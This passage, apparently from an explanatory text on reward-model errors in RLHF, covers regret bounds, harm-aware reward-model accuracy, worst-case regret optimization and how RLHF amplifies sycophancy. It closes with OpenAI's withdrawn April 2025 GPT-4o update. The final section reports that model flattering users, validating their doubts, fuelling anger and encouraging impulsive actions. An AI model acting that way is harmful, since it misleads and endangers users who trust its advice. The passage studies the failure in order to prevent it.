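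Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough, but the relative slowdown they guarantee is modest. If the best answer's starting probability is p, training on the true reward takes time of order at least p^(−14/13), while training on the reward with the error takes time of order at most 1/p. Ignoring constants, that is a factor of about 3 when p is one in a million. In both cases the policy eventually reaches the best answer, so the error affects regret only if training stops early. But if the model represents the best and mediocre answers as opposites, training on the true reward may never reach the best one.

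### Predicting which reward model trains best

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, which is how often it scores the preferred answer above the rejected ones. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware version that ignores a ranking mistake if every rejected answer still scores below the policy's average, because training would generally not make those answers more likely.

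They trained four small language models against 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the simulated truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. It also usually led to a better choice of reward model. (They call the loss from choosing the wrong one "regret", but it compares the choice only with the best of the 13 reward models, not with the best possible policy.)

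Even so, the correlations with improvement stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a single rank correlation must reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant, so the main evidence for the new measure is that the trend recurred with other prompts, another simulated truth and a separate language model as judge.

A variant of accuracy that gave less weight to improbable answers didn't consistently predict better, so mistakes about rare answers probably weren't the main reason ordinary accuracy predicted poorly. The choice of test data mattered more. Accuracy on a standard benchmark was a much worse predictor than accuracy on answers to the training prompts, as we would expect if the benchmark covers the wrong situations.

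Shang and colleagues also tested whether to reward partly correct answers. They asked a model to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting its response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When the model found one constraint much easier at the start, the half points could lead it to learn only that one, while the stricter reward could teach it both. In other cases, partial credit worked and the stricter reward failed. A model that almost never satisfies both constraints rarely earns the stricter reward, so it has little to learn from. Shang and colleagues cite work that starts with partial credit and then removes it.

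### Hedging against regret

A developer can choose a policy that limits the damage a reward model's errors could do, without trying to find those errors. Robust optimization usually means choosing the policy with the best worst-case reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes minimizing worst-case regret instead. Regret is measured for each plausible true reward by comparing the policy with the best policy for that reward.

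To see the difference, suppose three answers have inferred rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the errors in those rewards could add up to as much as 4.

| Policy | Probabilities | Average inferred reward | Worst-case true reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the inferred reward | 100%, 0%, 0% | 2 | −2 | 3 |
| Best worst-case reward | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1 | −0.33 | 3.67 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 58%, 33%, 8% | 1.5 | −0.83 | 2.17 |

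In the worst case for reward, the policy's most common answer is 4 points worse than it seems. The best protection is to give all three answers equal probability, which ignores everything the reward model has learned about their ranking. An equal split does badly on regret because the first answer might be even better than it seems, and the policy gives it only a third of the time.

The policy with the lowest worst-case regret follows a rule called water-filling. Here, we lower a threshold until the amounts by which the rewards exceed it add up to 4, which happens at −0.33. The second and third answers each get a probability equal to their excess divided by 4, and the first gets the rest. The policy nearly always gives the top answer if the possible error is small, and the probabilities become more equal as that error grows.

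A language model has too many possible answers to list, so the practical algorithm works with samples. It adds a bonus to answers with a high inferred reward but a low probability under the current policy. The allowance for error grows as the policy moves away from its starting point.

The researchers tested the new method on a language model with half a billion parameters, using a reward model that agreed with the gold model on 85.7 percent of pairs. They measured each method's highest gain in gold score during training, averaged over five runs. The new method reached 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two standard training algorithms, and 0.79 for the method that optimizes worst-case reward. Four other proposed remedies, including averaging several reward models, scored between 0.87 and 1.00, so every remedy except the new method did worse than the standard algorithms in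 this test.

The 13 percent improvement over GRPO is encouraging, but the researchers used the gold model to set the initial allowance for error and to tune other settings. They also needed it to find each method's peak, so a developer who has only the ordinary reward model wouldn't know when to stop training.

They also prove that if the inferred reward ranks every answer correctly, minimizing worst-case regret gives at least as much true reward as maximizing worst-case reward. But with a correct ranking, neither form of caution is needed, because simply maximizing the inferred reward gives zero regret.

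The method also can't correct for a terrible answer being ranked first, because the highest-scoring answer always gets at least as much probability as any other. In the three-action problem, the harmful reward ranks C first, so C would get at least a third of the probability and the regret would be at least 3.7. Unlike the pessimistic learner that avoided C, this method makes the same allowance for every answer to a prompt, however much data the reward model has on each answer.

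### Approval mistaken for benefit

Flattery is a case where people's judgments are the problem, unlike the earlier cases in this section, where the labels were good or engineers designed the reward themselves. A developer who trains on human preferences typically assumes that people prefer the answers that serve users best, but people may also prefer answers that agree with them. The Bradley-Terry model may then fit their choices perfectly and still give a reward that measures approval instead of benefit to users.

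Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse prompts in which the user states a false belief. Let p be the probability that the starting policy agrees with it. With a KL penalty of weight w, the trained policy agrees with probability

p m₁ / (p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀),

where m₁ is the average of exp(inferred reward/w) over the starting policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. Training increases agreement exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If p is 20 percent, every agreeing answer scores 1 point more than every correcting one, and w is 0.5, then agreement rises to 65 percent. A starting policy that never agrees with the false belief won't learn to, whatever the rewards are.

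When the penalty is strong, only the average rewards matter, so training increases agreement if agreeing answers have the higher average. A weaker penalty can reverse this. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while 10 percent of corrections are excellent and score 3 and the rest score 0. Agreeing answers average 1 and corrections average 0.3, so training under a strong penalty increases agreement. Once the penalty weight w falls below about 1.07, training reduces agreement by shifting the policy towards the excellent corrections.

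Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap to the annotators. For each pair containing an agreeing answer and a correcting answer, they compute the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing one, then average these over all pairs. If people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, this average equals the gap in average inferred reward.

The share of comparisons that agreeing answers win doesn't determine the gap in average reward between them and corrections. Suppose four fifths of agreeing answers beat corrections 80 percent of the time, and the rest win only one time in a thousand. Agreeing answers then win 64 percent of comparisons overall, but their average reward is 0.27 lower than that of corrections.

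If people's choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds can also wrongly predict whether training will increase or reduce agreement. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with two agreeing answers, a and b, and two corrections, c and d. People prefer b to d 98 percent of the time, d to c 94 percent and c to b 64 percent, so the preferences form a cycle that no single reward can reproduce. The average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, mostly because people prefer b to d so strongly. But the fitted reward is 0.066 lower on average for agreeing answers, so light training would reduce agreement.

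This is partly because fitted rewards follow the Borda count, the share of comparisons an answer wins, and agreeing answers win only 48 percent of their comparisons with corrections. If we swap the labels "agreeing" and "correcting", the annotators' average log-odds favour correction but the fitted reward favours flattery.

Shapira and colleagues prove that the log-odds give the right direction if they are large compared with the error in the fitted preference probabilities. In their example, with probabilities as extreme as 98 percent, the guarantee requires an average error below about 0.6 percentage points.

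To see how common the problem is, the researchers collected many factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. They had three public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. Best-of-n sampling then made a different language model agree more often on those prompts and less often on the others, as the theory predicts. The researchers had told the model that wrote the original answers either to support the user or to put accuracy first, so the reward models may have been responding partly to an encouraging tone.

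The smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement subtracts a penalty of w × log(m₁/m₀) from every agreeing answer whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. In the example where agreement rose from 20 to 65 percent, this penalty is 1 point, which equals the unearned advantage. To use it, a developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement and to know which beliefs are false. The researchers didn't test this correction in training.

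They also conjecture that flattery will be worse when the people who write the prompts also judge the answers, because people with a false belief will tend to favour answers that agree with it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a chatbot's users are feedback of this kind.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this, combined with other changes, had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

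The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers said the new model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the small number of users who had tried it in a trial seemed to like it.

The trial relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. If people approve of flattery, both the training signal and the trial will favour it. The expert testers provided a partly independent check because they compared the model with OpenAI's written standards for its behaviour.

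The case is good evidence about the direction of the failure, because an update that gave more weight to users' approval produced a model that users liked in a trial but that its developer later judged to be worse. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly contradicted the developer's written standards, which include a section against flattery.

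We can't calculate the policy regret, though, because nobody measured how much the flattery harmed users, judged by their own considered values, or how well the best available policy would have served them.

We also can't conclude that mistaking approval for benefit was the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI initially thought that each change may have contributed. OpenAI didn't report results from removing one change at a time. Fortune describes a hacker's claim that the model's hidden instructions before and after the withdrawal differed in ways that could have contributed to the flattery. OpenAI says it first responded by changing those instructions, which reduced much of the harm. That improvement doesn't show that the old instructions caused the problem, because new instructions can also suppress a tendency that came from training.

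OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process and give more weight to expert testers. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This change should help when users later notice that flattering advice has harmed them. But long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval, so it would miss the harm to someone who never discovers that the advice was wrong.
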